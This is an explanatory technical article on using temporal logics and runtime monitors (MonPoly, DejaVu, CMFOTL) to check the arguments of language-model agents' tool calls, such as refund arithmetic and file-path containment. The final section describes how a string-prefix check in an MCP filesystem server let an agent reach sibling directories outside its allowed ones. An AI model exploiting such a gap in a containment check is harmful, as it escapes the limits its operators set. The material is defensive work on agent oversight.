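# Arithmetic and string relations between tool-call arguments in temporal rules for language-model agents

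## Rules that compute with tool-call arguments

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next. It acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a named program with named arguments, such as `write_file` with a path or `grant_discount` with an invoice number and an amount. People who deploy agents often want to forbid certain sequences of calls. They can do this with a temporal rule, which constrains the order of events and the data in them. If they write the rule in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about time, a program can check whether the agent's calls follow it.

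The best-known temporal logics treat each event as a set of statements that are either true or false. This is enough for a rule such as "the agent writes no file before the user confirms a directory". Other rules depend on the values of the arguments, such as a rule that a refund must equal an invoice total minus a discount, or that a file must lie inside the directory the user confirmed. Gianola, Montali and Winkler (2026), in *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)*, give agents that carry out business tasks as a reason to go beyond true-or-false statements, since such agents constantly handle numbers, lists and other structured data. To express these rules, the logic needs subtraction, order or "lies inside" with their ordinary meanings. These additions create little difficulty when a program checks a session that has already happened, but they can make it much harder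 to reason about sessions that have not happened yet.

### Events and traces

An event is one recorded tool call with its arguments and, where available, its result. A trace is the finite sequence of events in one agent session. The following trace has four events.

| Event | Tool call | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_invoice` | invoice "A17" | total 120 |
| 2 | `grant_discount` | invoice "A17", amount 20 | done |
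| 3 | `confirm_directory` | path "/home/ana/reports" | user agrees |
| 4 | `write_file` | path "/home/ana/reports/june.txt" | done |

In a formula, event 1 becomes read_invoice("A17", 120) and event 2 becomes grant_discount("A17", 20). Each is a name followed by data values, and the last value in event 1 is the call's result.

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, describes infinite traces, which suits an operating system that should never stop. Agent sessions end, so the variant LTLf, which describes finite traces, fits them better. The main practical difference is at the end of the trace. The last event has no successor, so "at the next event, p" could reasonably count as true or as false there. LTLf therefore has two versions of "next", one for each reading.

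### Operators that refer to time

Seven operators are enough for the rules considered here. A statement formed with one of them is true or false at a particular event of the trace, and p and q stand for any statements.

| Operator | True at an event when | Example from the session |
|---|---|---|
| always p (G) | p holds at this event and at all later ones | at event 3, always "no discount" |
| eventually p (F) | p holds at this event or at some later one | at event 1, eventually `write_file` |
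| next p (X) | a next event exists and p holds there | at event 1, next `grant_discount` |
| weak next p | no next event exists, or p holds there | at event 4, weak next of anything |
| p until q (U) | q holds now or later, and p holds at every event before that | at event 1, "no `write_file`" until `confirm_directory` |
| once p (O) | p holds at this event or at some earlier one | at event 4, once `read_invoice` |
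| p since q (S) | q holds now or earlier, and p holds at every event after that | at event 4, "no discount" since `confirm_directory` |

Some of these operators are abbreviations. "Eventually p" means "true until p", and "always p" means "not eventually not p". *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) likewise defines "once p" as "true since p". It uses metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), which adds quantified data variables and time limits on the operators, such as "once within the last 30 days".

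A quantified variable can carry a value from one event to another. Take the rule that the agent discounts only invoices it has read:

always, for all i and a: grant_discount(i, a) → once (for some t: read_invoice(i, t))

At event 2 the variable i takes the value "A17". The operator "once" then moves the point of evaluation back to event 1 but leaves i unchanged, so the formula is true only if event 1 concerns the same invoice. Basin, Krstić and colleagues show in *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective* how a monitor, a program that reads events and reports violations, handles a rule of this shape. The monitor keeps a set of the values from the earlier kind of event (here, the invoices read). When the later kind of event arrives, it removes the stored values from the new ones and reports any that remain as violations.

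LTLf modulo theories, a more recent logic, connects events differently. In *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, Geatti, Gianola and Gigante (2022) give each data variable a value at every event and let a formula refer to its value at the next event. Their example formula describes a counter: x starts at 0, and next(x) = x + 1 must hold until x = 42. Quantifiers cannot contain temporal operators, so a formula that needs a value several events later must keep it in a separate variable and require that variable to stay constant in between.

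### Functions with a fixed meaning

The rule about reading an invoice before discounting it needs only equality, so a monitor only has to tell whether two invoice numbers are the same. Replacing "A17" with "B99" throughout the log would not change the verdict.

Now suppose that no discount may exceed half of the invoice total:

always, for all i and a: grant_discount(i, a) → for some t: (once read_invoice(i, t)) and a + a ≤ t

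At event 2 the values are a = 20 and t = 120, and the rule holds because 40 ≤ 120. Swapping 20 and 120 throughout the log makes the rule fail, because 240 > 20. The verdict now depends on the values themselves as well as on which of them are equal.

The symbols + and ≤ in this rule are interpreted, which means that they have their usual, fixed meanings. An uninterpreted function has no fixed meaning. Microsoft's *Uninterpreted Functions and Constants*, part of the guide to its solver Z3, explains that such a function can behave in any way that fits the stated constraints and gives equal outputs for equal inputs. A function customer(i), which assigns a customer to each invoice, can often stay uninterpreted. For example, a program can conclude that two discounts on invoice "A17" went to the same customer without knowing the customer's name.

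Treating + and × as uninterpreted functions is sometimes enough to show that constraints conflict. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Sebastiani and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three constraints: a × (f(b) + f(c)) = d, b × (f(a) + f(c)) ≠ d, and a = b. Since a = b, f(a) = f(b), so the two sums are equal, and so are the two products. But the first two constraints require one product to equal d and the other not to. The half-of-the-total rule can't be decided this way, because it depends on what the arithmetic operations mean.

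A theory is a domain of values together with its interpreted functions and relations, for instance the integers with addition and order. An SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") is a program that takes a constraint and determines whether some values from the theory make it true. For the constraint

a + a ≤ 120 and a > 50

the answer is yes, and a = 55 is a solution. For a constraint that Barrett and his co-authors use,

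x < y and not (x < y + 0)

the answer is no over the integers, because y + 0 is y. If + were uninterpreted, the same constraint would have solutions, since y + 0 could then be any number at all, including one below x.

Many solvers split the work between two components. The first treats each comparison as a true-or-false statement and picks a combination of truth values that satisfies the "and", "or" and "not" of the formula. The second, built for the theory, checks whether any values of the variables fit that combination. If none do, the first picks another. This procedure always ends with the right answer for constraints without quantifiers in linear arithmetic, which has addition, order and multiplication by constants but no product of two variables. Some theories of strings have equally reliable methods. No method can always succeed on constraints with products of two integer variables,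 so a solver may return "unknown".

### Three questions about one rule

Suppose a manager has promised a customer a discount of 50. The agent may raise the discount step by step but may never lower it, and at some point the discount must be exactly 50. Let d be the discount in force after each event. In LTLf modulo theories the rule is

always (next(d) ≥ d) and eventually (d = 50)

where next(d) is the weak version, which makes no demand at the last event. (The strong version would require every event to have a successor, and no finite trace could meet it.) In the four-event session d takes the values 0, 20, 20 and 20.

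Trace checking means deciding whether the events recorded so far obey the rule. A program makes three comparisons, 20 ≥ 0 once and 20 ≥ 20 twice, and then looks for a 50. It finds none, so the trace does not yet obey the rule. Every number in this calculation comes from the log. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart equate trace checking with the word problem, which is deciding whether a given sequence belongs to a set of permitted sequences. For most logics, this is far easier than examining all the executions of a system.

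Tools have done such arithmetic on real logs for years. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes a monitor for MFOTL and demonstrates it on a policy that limits each user's withdrawals to $10,000 over 30 days. In the example log, Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, and the monitor reports her with the sum of 12,000. Charlie withdraws $11,000 in total, but his two withdrawals are 40 days apart, so he is within the limit. The first version of MonPoly had no arithmetic functions; its developers added them later because policies so often contain them. In a case study with Google, they split logs of more than 26 billion events and checked the pieces in parallel.

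MonPoly and several related monitors accept an equation such as x = t − a only where other parts of the formula have already supplied values for t and a. The monitor then calculates x, so it never has to search for numbers that make the equation true.

Anticipatory monitoring decides after each event whether any continuation could still satisfy or violate the rule. After event 4 the discount is 20, and the promise is still open because a fifth event could raise the discount to 50. If the fifth event raises it to 60 instead, trace checking gives the same answer as before, that the rule does not hold yet. But the discount cannot go back down, so the rule will never hold, and an anticipatory monitor reports this at once. To do so, it has to show that if 60 ≤ d6 ≤ d7 and so on, none of these future discounts can be 50. For any fixed number of further events, this is one constraint for an SMT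 solver, but the number of further events has no limit.

Bauer and his co-authors solved this problem completely for LTL without data. Their monitors return "true" if every continuation satisfies the rule, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. In one of their examples, a program must not start a thread before its initialisation is complete. The verdict is inconclusive until the program either starts a thread or completes initialisation, and final from then on. They build one automaton for the rule and one for its negation, mark the states from which success is still possible, and merge the two into a single finite-state machine. In the worst case, the machine's size is doubly exponential in the length of the rule. For a standard collection of practical rules, almost all the machines had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. This construction does not carry over directly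 to the rule about the promised discount, because d has infinitely many possible values.

A set of one or more rules is satisfiable if at least one trace obeys all of them. Satisfiability can be checked before any event has happened, so every value is unknown. The discount rule is satisfiable because a trace of one event with d = 50 obeys it. Suppose a second department adds a rule that d must be at least 60 from the first event on. Each rule is reasonable alone, but no trace obeys both. A program that searches for a trace by trying each length in turn will never finish. It needs an argument that covers every length, which here is that d starts at 60 or more and never falls, so it is never 50.

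### When an algorithm is certain to finish

A problem is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the correct answer for every instance. Trace checking is usually decidable because a program only has to evaluate computable functions on finitely many known values. However, a rule may mention a value that no event contains, as when Geatti and his co-authors express "x is even" as "for some y, x = y + y". Because x is still known, a method for linear integer arithmetic can determine whether y exists.

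Anticipatory monitoring and satisfiability range over traces of every length and all the values in them, and both can be undecidable. Geatti and colleagues show that satisfiability in LTLf modulo theories is undecidable in general, already for integers with addition and order. If the underlying theory is decidable, their procedure finds a trace whenever one exists, but it may run forever when none does. Gianola and colleagues report that anticipation becomes undecidable even with simple forms of arithmetic. In MFOTL, every trace violates an unsatisfiable policy, so an ideal monitor would report the violation before the first event arrives. But satisfiability in MFOTL is undecidable, which is why the monitors of Basin and his co-authors report nothing about events beyond those they have read.

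Decidable problems can still take a lot of time or memory to solve. A problem is in PSPACE if an algorithm can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially with the input length n, say as n² or n³, although the running time may be exponential. It is PSPACE-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE. Satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for both plain LTL and LTLf. The problem is easier if the length of the trace is bounded. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) cites a result by Fionda and Greco that it is then NP-complete, so a program can at least verify a proposed answer quickly.

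Quantifying over data makes satisfiability harder to check, even without arithmetic. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki, 2022) finds that satisfiability is complete for exponential space in several restricted logics, including one that allows only a single variable, so the memory needed may grow exponentially.

Arithmetic within a single event does not make satisfiability undecidable. Take the rule "always x > 5, and eventually x < 0". Once a solver has established that no number is both above 5 and below 0, a program can treat the two comparisons as ordinary true-or-false statements. Geatti et al. prove that if a formula never mentions a value at the next event, plain LTLf can express the same pattern of true and false statements. This replacement fails for next(x) = x + 1, because each value depends on the one before it and x can grow without limit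 over a trace.

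## A refund that must equal an invoice total minus a discount

Suppose an agent handles returns for an online shop. When a customer sends back everything on an invoice, the agent should refund what the customer paid, which is the invoice total minus the discount. Three kinds of event matter here. The event invoice(i, t) records that the agent read invoice i and found the total t, discount(i, d) records that it granted a discount of d on that invoice, and refund(i, a) records that it paid back the amount a. All amounts are whole numbers of cents. In MFOTL the rule is

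always, for all i and a: refund(i, a) → for some t and d: (once invoice(i, t)) and (once discount(i, d)) and a = t − d

Because i appears in all three events, the total and the discount must belong to the invoice that the agent refunds.

### Checking the rule event by event

MonPoly searches for violations. As Basin and colleagues explain, it works on the negation of the rule, without the leading "always" and "for all", and reports every combination of values that makes this negation true. In MonPoly's notation, the negated refund rule is

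```
refund(i,a) AND NOT EXISTS t,d.
  ((ONCE invoice(i,t)) AND (ONCE discount(i,d)) AND a = t - d)
```

The monitor evaluates the formula from the inside out and stores the intermediate results as finite tables. One table holds the invoices read so far with their totals t, and another holds the discounts d. The monitor pairs rows that have the same invoice number, computes t − d for each pair, and then drops t and d. The result is a table of permitted refunds, and any refund missing from it is a violation.

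| Event | Invoices | Discounts | Permitted refunds | Violation reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. invoice("A17", 12000) | (A17, 12000) | none | none | none |
| 2. discount("A17", 1500) | (A17, 12000) | (A17, 1500) | (A17, 10500) | none |
| 3. refund("A17", 10500) | (A17, 12000) | (A17, 1500) | (A17, 10500) | none |
| 4. refund("A17", 10550) | (A17, 12000) | (A17, 1500) | (A17, 10500) | (A17, 10550) |

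The refund at event 4 is 50 cents too high, and the monitor reports the invoice number together with the wrong amount.

The table also shows two weaknesses in the rule. First, after event 1 it permits no refund, so the agent could never refund an invoice that has no discount. Whoever writes the rule can fix this by also allowing a refund equal to the total if no discount on this invoice has occurred. Second, the agent could refund 10,500 twice and both refunds would pass. To prevent this, the rule must also require that no refund for the same invoice occurred before the current event. "Once" includes the current event, so the formula must first step back one event with the operator "previous".

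If the monitor reads an event only after the tool has run, a wrong refund has already been sent. To prevent this, an operator can send the requested call to the monitor first and run the tool only if the monitor reports no violation. Agent-C, an enforcement system that has its own refund rule, uses an SMT solver to check each call.

### A second discount

If the agent grants a second discount of 2,000 on the same invoice before it pays any refund, the discount table has two rows for A17. The join then produces two permitted refunds, 12,000 − 1,500 = 10,500 and 12,000 − 2,000 = 10,000, because "once discount(i, d)" is true for every discount that has occurred.

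If a new discount replaces the old one, only 10,000 is correct. The operator "since" can express this. The latest discount on invoice i is d if

(for no e: discount(i, e)) since discount(i, d)

This condition holds if discount(i, d) occurred and no discount on the same invoice has occurred since. If it replaces "once discount(i, d)", then when a discount arrives, the monitor deletes the rows in its table with the same invoice number and then adds the new row.

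| Event | Permitted with "once" | Permitted with "since" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. invoice("A17", 12000) | none | none |
| 2. discount("A17", 1500) | 10500 | 10500 |
| 3. discount("A17", 2000) | 10500, 10000 | 10000 |
| 4. refund("A17", 10500) | 10500, 10000 | 10000 |

The monitor reports the refund at event 4 if the rule uses "since", but not if it uses "once". The rule also needs "since" for invoice totals if someone can correct an invoice after the agent first reads it.

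This repair relies on the order of events. MonPoly allows several events at one time point and treats them as unordered. If an agent makes two discount calls in parallel and both are logged at the same time point, both discounts count as the latest and the rule again accepts two amounts. The logging program should therefore give each call its own time point.

The shop might instead intend to subtract the sum of the discounts. Then the right refund is 12,000 − 3,500 = 8,500, which neither version permits. MonPoly has a SUM operator, but its tables are sets, so two discounts of 1,500 on the same invoice would form a single row and the sum would be 1,500 instead of 3,000. Basin and colleagues avoid this by including each event's position in its row, which keeps equal amounts in separate rows. A rule about refunds in instalments needs the same precaution.

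### How a monitor evaluates arithmetic

MonPoly can compute a term (an expression such as t − d) once other parts of the formula have supplied values for its variables. It does this one table row at a time (Lima Graf, Krstić and Schneider, *Metric First-order Temporal Logic with Complex Data Types*, 2023). How it can use the result depends on the kind of condition and on which values it already has.

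| Condition | Variables with known values | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| a = t − d | t, d | computes a and adds it to each row |
| a = t − d | a, t, d | keeps the rows where the equation is true |
| a ≤ t − d | a, t, d | keeps the rows where the inequality is true |
| a ≤ t − d | t, d | MonPoly rejects the formula |

The refund rule uses the first of these cases. The equation gives exactly one value of a for each pair of t and d, so the table stays finite. MonPoly rejects the last case because infinitely many integers are at most 10,500, so the table would be infinite.

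MonPoly can compute a variable's value from an equation only if the variable stands alone on one side. If no other part of the formula supplies the value of a, the rule's author has to write a = t − d, because MonPoly doesn't rearrange a + d = t.

Suppose the shop also accepts partial returns, so that the refund may be at most the total minus the discount. Changing "=" to "<=" in the MonPoly formula makes it unacceptable, because the part after NOT no longer supplies values for a. The author can solve this by repeating refund(i, a) inside the brackets:

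```
refund(i,a) AND NOT EXISTS t,d.
  (refund(i,a) AND (ONCE invoice(i,t)) AND
   (ONCE discount(i,d)) AND a <= t - d)
```

The inner refund(i, a) supplies the amount, and the inequality then filters. A shorter formula that only searches for refunds with a > t − d would catch refunds that are too high, but it would miss a refund for an invoice that the agent never read, since there would be no t to compare with.

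Basin and colleagues mention a more general form of their algorithm that can handle some infinite sets by representing intermediate results as automata, which are finite machines. This form doesn't need the restrictions on negation and quantifiers, but it is much slower, and MonPoly uses finite tables instead.

A mistake in the monitor could let a wrong refund through, so some researchers have proved their monitors correct. *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Schneider and Traytel, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof for VeriMon, a monitor that uses a simplified version of MonPoly's algorithm. VeriMon's developers also compared its output with that of two unverified monitors and found discrepancies. Lima Graf and colleagues report that the VeriMon project later formalised MonPoly's rules for numeric types.

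Two further projects extend this approach. Huerta y Munive (2022), in *Relaxing safety for metric first-order temporal logic via dynamic free variables*, defines a larger class of formulas whose tables are certain to stay finite, adds it to an existing monitor and proves that the monitor's output is correct. Rule authors then have less to rewrite by hand. A line such as "(A17, 10550)" reports a violation without giving the reason, so Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel, in *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, present a monitor that adds a proof tree deriving the verdict step by step from the events and the parts of the formula.

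### DejaVu and its two phases

DejaVu, a monitor by Klaus Havelund, Doron Peled and Dogan Ulus, stores data differently. According to *First-order temporal logic monitoring with BDDs*, it has to handle event values that may be unbounded and unknown in advance. DejaVu gives each new value a binary code when it first appears. A set of values then becomes a set of bit patterns, which DejaVu stores as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph that tests one bit at a time and shares its repeated parts.

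BDDs make "and", "or" and "not" easy to compute. They can also represent "every value except these", so DejaVu has less trouble with negation than a monitor with finite tables. However, the codes show only whether two values are the same or different, and have no numerical meaning. If 12,000 appears first and gets code 0, and 1,500 gets code 1, subtracting the codes gives −1, while the actual difference is 10,500.

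Havelund, Katsaros and colleagues (2024), in *TP-DejaVu*, therefore put another program in front of DejaVu. In the first phase, this program reads the events, does arithmetic and comparisons on the most recent ones, and passes modified events on. In the second, DejaVu relates events that may lie far apart. They split the work this way because it keeps the computation per event small.

The refund rule is harder to split into phases. The first phase could store the latest total and the latest discount, subtract the discount from the total when a refund arrives, and label the refund "correct" or "wrong". This works as long as the agent finishes one invoice before it starts another. If the agent reads invoice B20 between the discount and the refund for A17, the first phase subtracts A17's discount from B20's total.

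The rule can avoid arithmetic on events that are far apart if the refund call must also state the total and discount it relies on. The event then becomes refund(i, a, t, d), and the first phase can check a = t − d within that single event. The second phase checks that invoice(i, t) and discount(i, d) occurred earlier, which requires only equality. In a later version of the checking tool, users can write the first phase in Python, where a program can keep one total per invoice.

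### Invoices with nested data

So far each event has been a flat list of values, but tool calls usually contain JSON, a text format for nested data. An invoice might look like this:

```
{"id": "A17", "lines": [{"amount": 7000}, {"amount": 5000}],
 "discount": 1500}
```

MonPoly's original language accepts only integers, floating-point numbers and strings as arguments, so a separate program has to turn the invoice into a flat event, which can introduce errors. When Lima Graf and colleagues used MonPoly to check the Internet Computer, a large distributed system with detailed JSON logs, they had to adjust the conversion and the rules by hand whenever the log format changed, and keep the two consistent.

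CMFOTL extends MFOTL with records, lists, optional fields and functions. The user declares the shape of each event, and the monitor reads the JSON directly. A rule can compute the invoice total by adding up the lines, here 7,000 + 5,000 = 12,000. It can also treat the discount as an optional field and use 0 when the field is missing.

Adding up a list of any length requires repetition, and a rule with unrestricted repetition might run forever. CMFOTL allows only a "fold", which processes each element of a finite structure once and combines the results. Lima Graf and colleagues prove that evaluating any well-typed term always ends. HLola, a monitor that takes its data types and functions from the programming language Haskell, allows more general computations but doesn't guarantee that they end.

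The type system catches some arithmetic mistakes before monitoring starts. Addition works on two integers or two floating-point numbers, but not on one of each. If one tool reports cents as an integer and another reports euros with a decimal point, the monitor rejects a rule that adds them. It can't detect the mistake if both tools report integers, one in cents and the other in whole euros.

Lima Graf and colleagues measured running times on randomly generated logs, using a 2.5 GHz laptop processor. Their "session" rule requires a recent login before each visit to a protected page. The "logout" rule requires a logout within 600 seconds of each login. The "boxes" rule reports parcels that contain more than ten boxes, including boxes within boxes.

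| Rule and input | 100,000 events | 400,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| session, nested JSON | 0.89 s | 6.19 s |
| session, flat events | 0.28 s | 1.09 s |
| logout, nested JSON | 0.84 s | 5.86 s |
| logout, flat events | 0.18 s | 0.71 s |
| boxes, nested JSON | 1.46 s | 11.91 s |

Flat events were three to eight times faster, not counting the time needed to produce them. Of these rules, only "boxes" adds numbers. It never refers to earlier events, yet it took about 15 microseconds per event on the shorter log and about 30 on the longer one. At the slower rate, an agent session with 1,000 tool calls would need 0.03 seconds. But none of the tests matches stored rows by arithmetic, which can take far longer than adding up a list.

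### The cost of matching by arithmetic

Matching records by invoice number greatly reduces the comparisons needed to check the refund rule. Suppose the log contains 1,000 invoices with one discount each. A monitor that compared every invoice with every discount would make 1,000,000 comparisons. With an index, a data structure that finds all rows with a given invoice number, it needs 1,000 lookups to build the table of permitted refunds. If it starts from the refund, it needs only one lookup among the invoices, one among the discounts, and one subtraction.

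The order of terms in the formula can affect the size of the monitor's intermediate tables. The version that puts refund(i, a) first inside the inner brackets lets the monitor discard all other invoices early. Basin and colleagues likewise advise users to rewrite formulas to keep these tables small.

Now consider a customer who returns the goods from two invoices and receives one refund. The refund event contains only an amount, and the rule requires this amount to be the sum of two earlier invoices:

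refund(a) → for some i, j, t and u: (once invoice(i, t)) and (once invoice(j, u)) and i ≠ j and a = t + u

The two invoices have no value in common, so the monitor has no number to look up. If it forms all pairs first and then tests the equation, 1,000 invoices give

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

pairs, and 10,000 invoices give almost 50 million. A monitor that doesn't recognise (i, j) and (j, i) as the same pair does twice as much work.

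The equation can help if the author solves it for one of its terms. When a refund arrives, a is known. For each invoice with total t, the monitor can compute u = a − t and look for an invoice with exactly this total. In MonPoly's notation the inner part becomes

```
refund(a) AND (ONCE invoice(i,t)) AND u = a - t
  AND (ONCE invoice(j,u)) AND NOT i = j
```

The equation now gives u a value before the monitor joins the second invoice table, so the last join can match rows on u. With an index on the totals, this takes 1,000 lookups for 1,000 invoices instead of 499,500 tests, and 10,000 lookups for 10,000 invoices. If the monitor joins tables by comparing every pair of rows, the rewritten formula saves memory but little time.

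Solving for one term always removes exactly one table from the search. If a refund equals the sum of three invoices, 1,000 invoices give 166,167,000 combinations. Solving for the third total still leaves 499,500 pairs, each of which needs a lookup. If the refund may cover any number of invoices, the task becomes the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. For moderate amounts in whole cents, a program can still solve it by recording which sums are reachable, which takes about 10.5 million steps for 1,000 invoices and a refund of 10,500 cents. But MFOTL has no variables for sets of invoices, so the rule would need a separate formula for each number of invoices.

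None of these searches is necessary if the refund call has to name the invoices it covers. Checking the event refund(a, i, j) takes two lookups and one addition.

Memory use also grows without a time limit, because the monitor has to keep a record of every invoice in case a refund follows. If the shop accepts returns for only 30 days, the rule can use "once within the last 30 days", and the monitor can delete older records.

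### Percentages and rounding

Many discounts are percentages. A discount of 15% on 12,000 cents is exactly 1,800 cents, but on 9,999 cents it is 1,499.85. The shop has to round this, and the rule must round the same way. Rounding to the nearest cent gives a discount of 1,500 and a refund of 8,499. Cutting off the fraction gives 1,499 and 8,500. A monitor with the wrong convention would report a correct refund as a violation.

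With whole numbers, an author can express rounding to the nearest cent as

d = (t × p + 50) / 100

where p is the percentage and the division drops the remainder. For t = 9,999 and p = 15, this is 150,035 / 100, which gives 1,500. The multiplication has to come first. In CMFOTL, dividing one integer by another gives an integer, so 15 / 100 is 0 and t × (15 / 100) is 0 for every invoice. The formula also assumes that the amounts are not negative, which may fail for credit notes.

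The rule also needs to specify how to round exact halves. A discount of 15% on 1,030 cents is 154.5 cents. The formula above rounds this up to 155, but some accounting software rounds halves to the nearest even number, which gives 154. The total discount also depends on when the rounding happens. If an invoice has three lines of 104 cents and a 10% discount, rounding the discount on each line gives 3 × 10 = 30 cents. Rounding once at the end gives 31, because 10% of 312 is 31.2.

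An author who doesn't know the shop's convention for halves can accept either result with

−50 ≤ 100 × (t − a) − p × t ≤ 50

For t = 1,030 and p = 15, this accepts only refunds of 875 and 876. These inequalities can only filter values of a, so the refund event has to supply a. The product p × t causes no difficulty here because the log contains both numbers and no solver has to search for them.

### Currencies

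The number 12,000 could mean 120 dollars, counted in cents, or 12,000 yen, since the yen has no smaller unit in use. The Kuwaiti dinar has 1,000 subunits rather than 100. A rule that ignores currency may subtract amounts in different units. The simplest protection is to add the same currency variable c as an argument to all three events, as in refund(i, a, c). The join then pairs only rows that match in both invoice number and currency, and the arithmetic doesn't change.

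If the shop refunds a euro invoice in dollars, the rule also needs an exchange rate. Let rate(r) record how many dollars 10,000 euros are worth, so that r = 10,837 means a rate of 1.0837. A refund of 10,500 euro cents is then 10,500 × 10,837 / 10,000 = 11,378.85 dollar cents, which has to be rounded to 11,379.

The author must also decide which day's rate applies. The latest rate is r if

(for no s: rate(s)) since rate(r)

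If this condition is next to "once invoice(i, t)", the monitor evaluates it when the refund is made and uses the rate at that time. If it is inside the brackets, as in "once (invoice(i, t) and the latest rate is r)", the monitor evaluates it at the time of the invoice and uses the older rate. The two rules can therefore require different refunds, even though they differ only in the position of a bracket.

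### Binary floating point

Using whole cents avoids the rounding errors that can occur when a tool reports amounts such as 0.30. Most programs store such numbers in binary floating point, which represents fractions as sums of halves, quarters, eighths and so on. Of the hundred possible cent values, it can represent only .00, .25, .50 and .75 exactly. In the usual 64-bit format, 0.3 − 0.1 gives 0.19999999999999998 instead of the stored value of 0.2, so an invoice of 0.30 with a discount of 0.10 and a refund of 0.20 would violate a = t − d.

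Tests can easily miss this error. A test with an invoice of 120.00, a discount of 15.00 and a refund of 105.00 passes, because all three numbers are whole and the format stores them exactly.

MonPoly has a floating-point type and a function that converts floating-point numbers to integers, but converting at the wrong point preserves the rounding error. In floating point, 0.29 × 100 gives 28.999999999999996. If the conversion drops the fraction, as the standard one does in OCaml, which MonPoly is written in, the result is 28 cents. For positive amounts, adding 0.5 before the conversion rounds to the nearest cent, which gives the correct 29 here.

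The condition can instead allow a tolerance, such as −0.005 < a − (t − d) < 0.005. This accepts the refund of 0.20, but the monitor can no longer use the condition to compute a. The fast method for the sum of two invoices also no longer works, because an index finds only exact matches. The monitor would need to search a sorted list of totals for values within a range.

JSON makes the problem more likely because many programs read any JSON number with a decimal point as binary floating point. CMFOTL has integers and floating-point numbers but no decimal type, so the safest fix is in the tool itself, which can report 30 cents as the integer 30.

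## A file path that must lie inside a confirmed directory

A rule about files needs a relation between two strings, whereas a rule about refunds needs arithmetic. In the four-event session, the user confirms the directory "/home/ana/reports", and the agent then writes "/home/ana/reports/june.txt". To permit this write but forbid one to "/home/ana/taxes", the rule has to require the written path to lie inside the confirmed directory. Anthropic's own file tool got this check wrong until July 2025, even though the check looks simpler than subtraction.

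### The flaw in the Filesystem MCP server

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard from Anthropic that lets language-model programs such as Claude Desktop call tools offered by other programs, called MCP servers. Anthropic's reference Filesystem server can read, write, list and move files. Whoever starts it names one or more allowed directories, and the server should refuse every path outside them.

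The server first normalised the requested path, which removes parts such as "..", and then ran this test for each allowed directory:

```
normalizedRequested.startsWith(dir)
```

A prefix test only checks whether the file path starts with the text of the directory path. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*, a security blog post, shows how this fails with two neighbouring directories, "/mnt/finance/data" and "/mnt/finance/data-archived". If the user allows only the first, the test also accepts everything in the second, because those paths also start with "/mnt/finance/data".

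Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate found the flaw and reported it on 30 March 2025. Anthropic acknowledged the report on 1 May. The blog's author found the flaw independently and reported it on 1 June, and Anthropic released a corrected version on 1 July. The public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2025-53110. In Beber's tests, Claude looked up the list of allowed directories after one such access and remarked that this might be a security vulnerability, but the server had already opened the directory.

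OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists the affected versions as those up to 0.6.2 and those from 2025.1.14 until the fix in 2025.7.1. In the older numbering, the OSV text gives 0.6.3 as the first safe version, while NVD's *CVE-2025-53110 Detail* (2025), from the US National Vulnerability Database, gives 0.6.4. Both also list 2025.7.1 as safe, so users should install that version or a later one. FreshPorts' *mcp-server-filesystem* (2026) lists version 2026.1.14, which is easy to confuse with the affected 2025.1.14.

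GitHub rated the severity at 7.3 out of 10, or "high", under version 4.0 of the CVSS scale. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) gives 9.6, or "critical", under version 3.1. The two versions calculate scores differently, and NVD has published no score of its own.

### Text prefix and path prefix

Let p and d be absolute paths after normalisation. If d is not the root directory "/", then p lies inside d if

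p = d, or p begins with d + "/"

If d is the root, every absolute path lies inside it. The root needs its own case because d + "/" would be "//", and no normalised path begins with that. A function in an MCP project listed by Glama, a catalogue of MCP servers, follows this definition and adds a case for Windows drives such as "C:\".

The following table applies three tests to four paths, with "/home/ana/reports" as the allowed directory. The third column shows the test in the flawed server.

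| Path | Text prefix, path as received | Text prefix after normalisation | Correct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| /home/ana/reports | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| /home/ana/reports/june.txt | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| /home/ana/reports-old/june.txt | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| /home/ana/reports/../taxes/june.txt | accepts | rejects | rejects |

The last path normalises to "/home/ana/taxes/june.txt", so the server handled it correctly. Its mistake concerned only siblings such as "reports-old".

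On normalised paths, the text test never rejects a path that the correct test accepts, since anything that begins with d + "/" also begins with d. A developer who tries only permitted paths therefore won't notice the error. If the same test decides which directories are forbidden, it blocks too much, so a ban on "reports" also blocks "reports-old". Wildcard patterns, which policy languages such as Cedar offer, allow the same error. The pattern "/home/ana/reports*" also matches "/home/ana/reports-old", which "/home/ana/reports/*" excludes.

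The error is harder to make if a program treats a path as a sequence of names:

/home/ana/reports = (home, ana, reports)

/home/ana/reports-old/june.txt = (home, ana, reports-old, june.txt)

Now p lies inside d exactly when the sequence for d is a prefix of the sequence for p. Here the third names differ, so the file is outside. The root is the empty sequence, which is a prefix of every sequence, so it no longer needs a separate case. This definition agrees with the one for text because a name can't contain "/", so if p begins with d + "/", the last name of d is also a complete name in p.

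To normalise a path, a program can treat it as a sequence of names. It reads the names from left to right, skips empty names and ".", and removes the last name it kept whenever it reaches "..". For the last path in the table, the sequence of kept names is first (home, ana, reports), then (home, ana), and finally (home, ana, taxes, june.txt). At the root, ".." has no effect because there is no name to remove.

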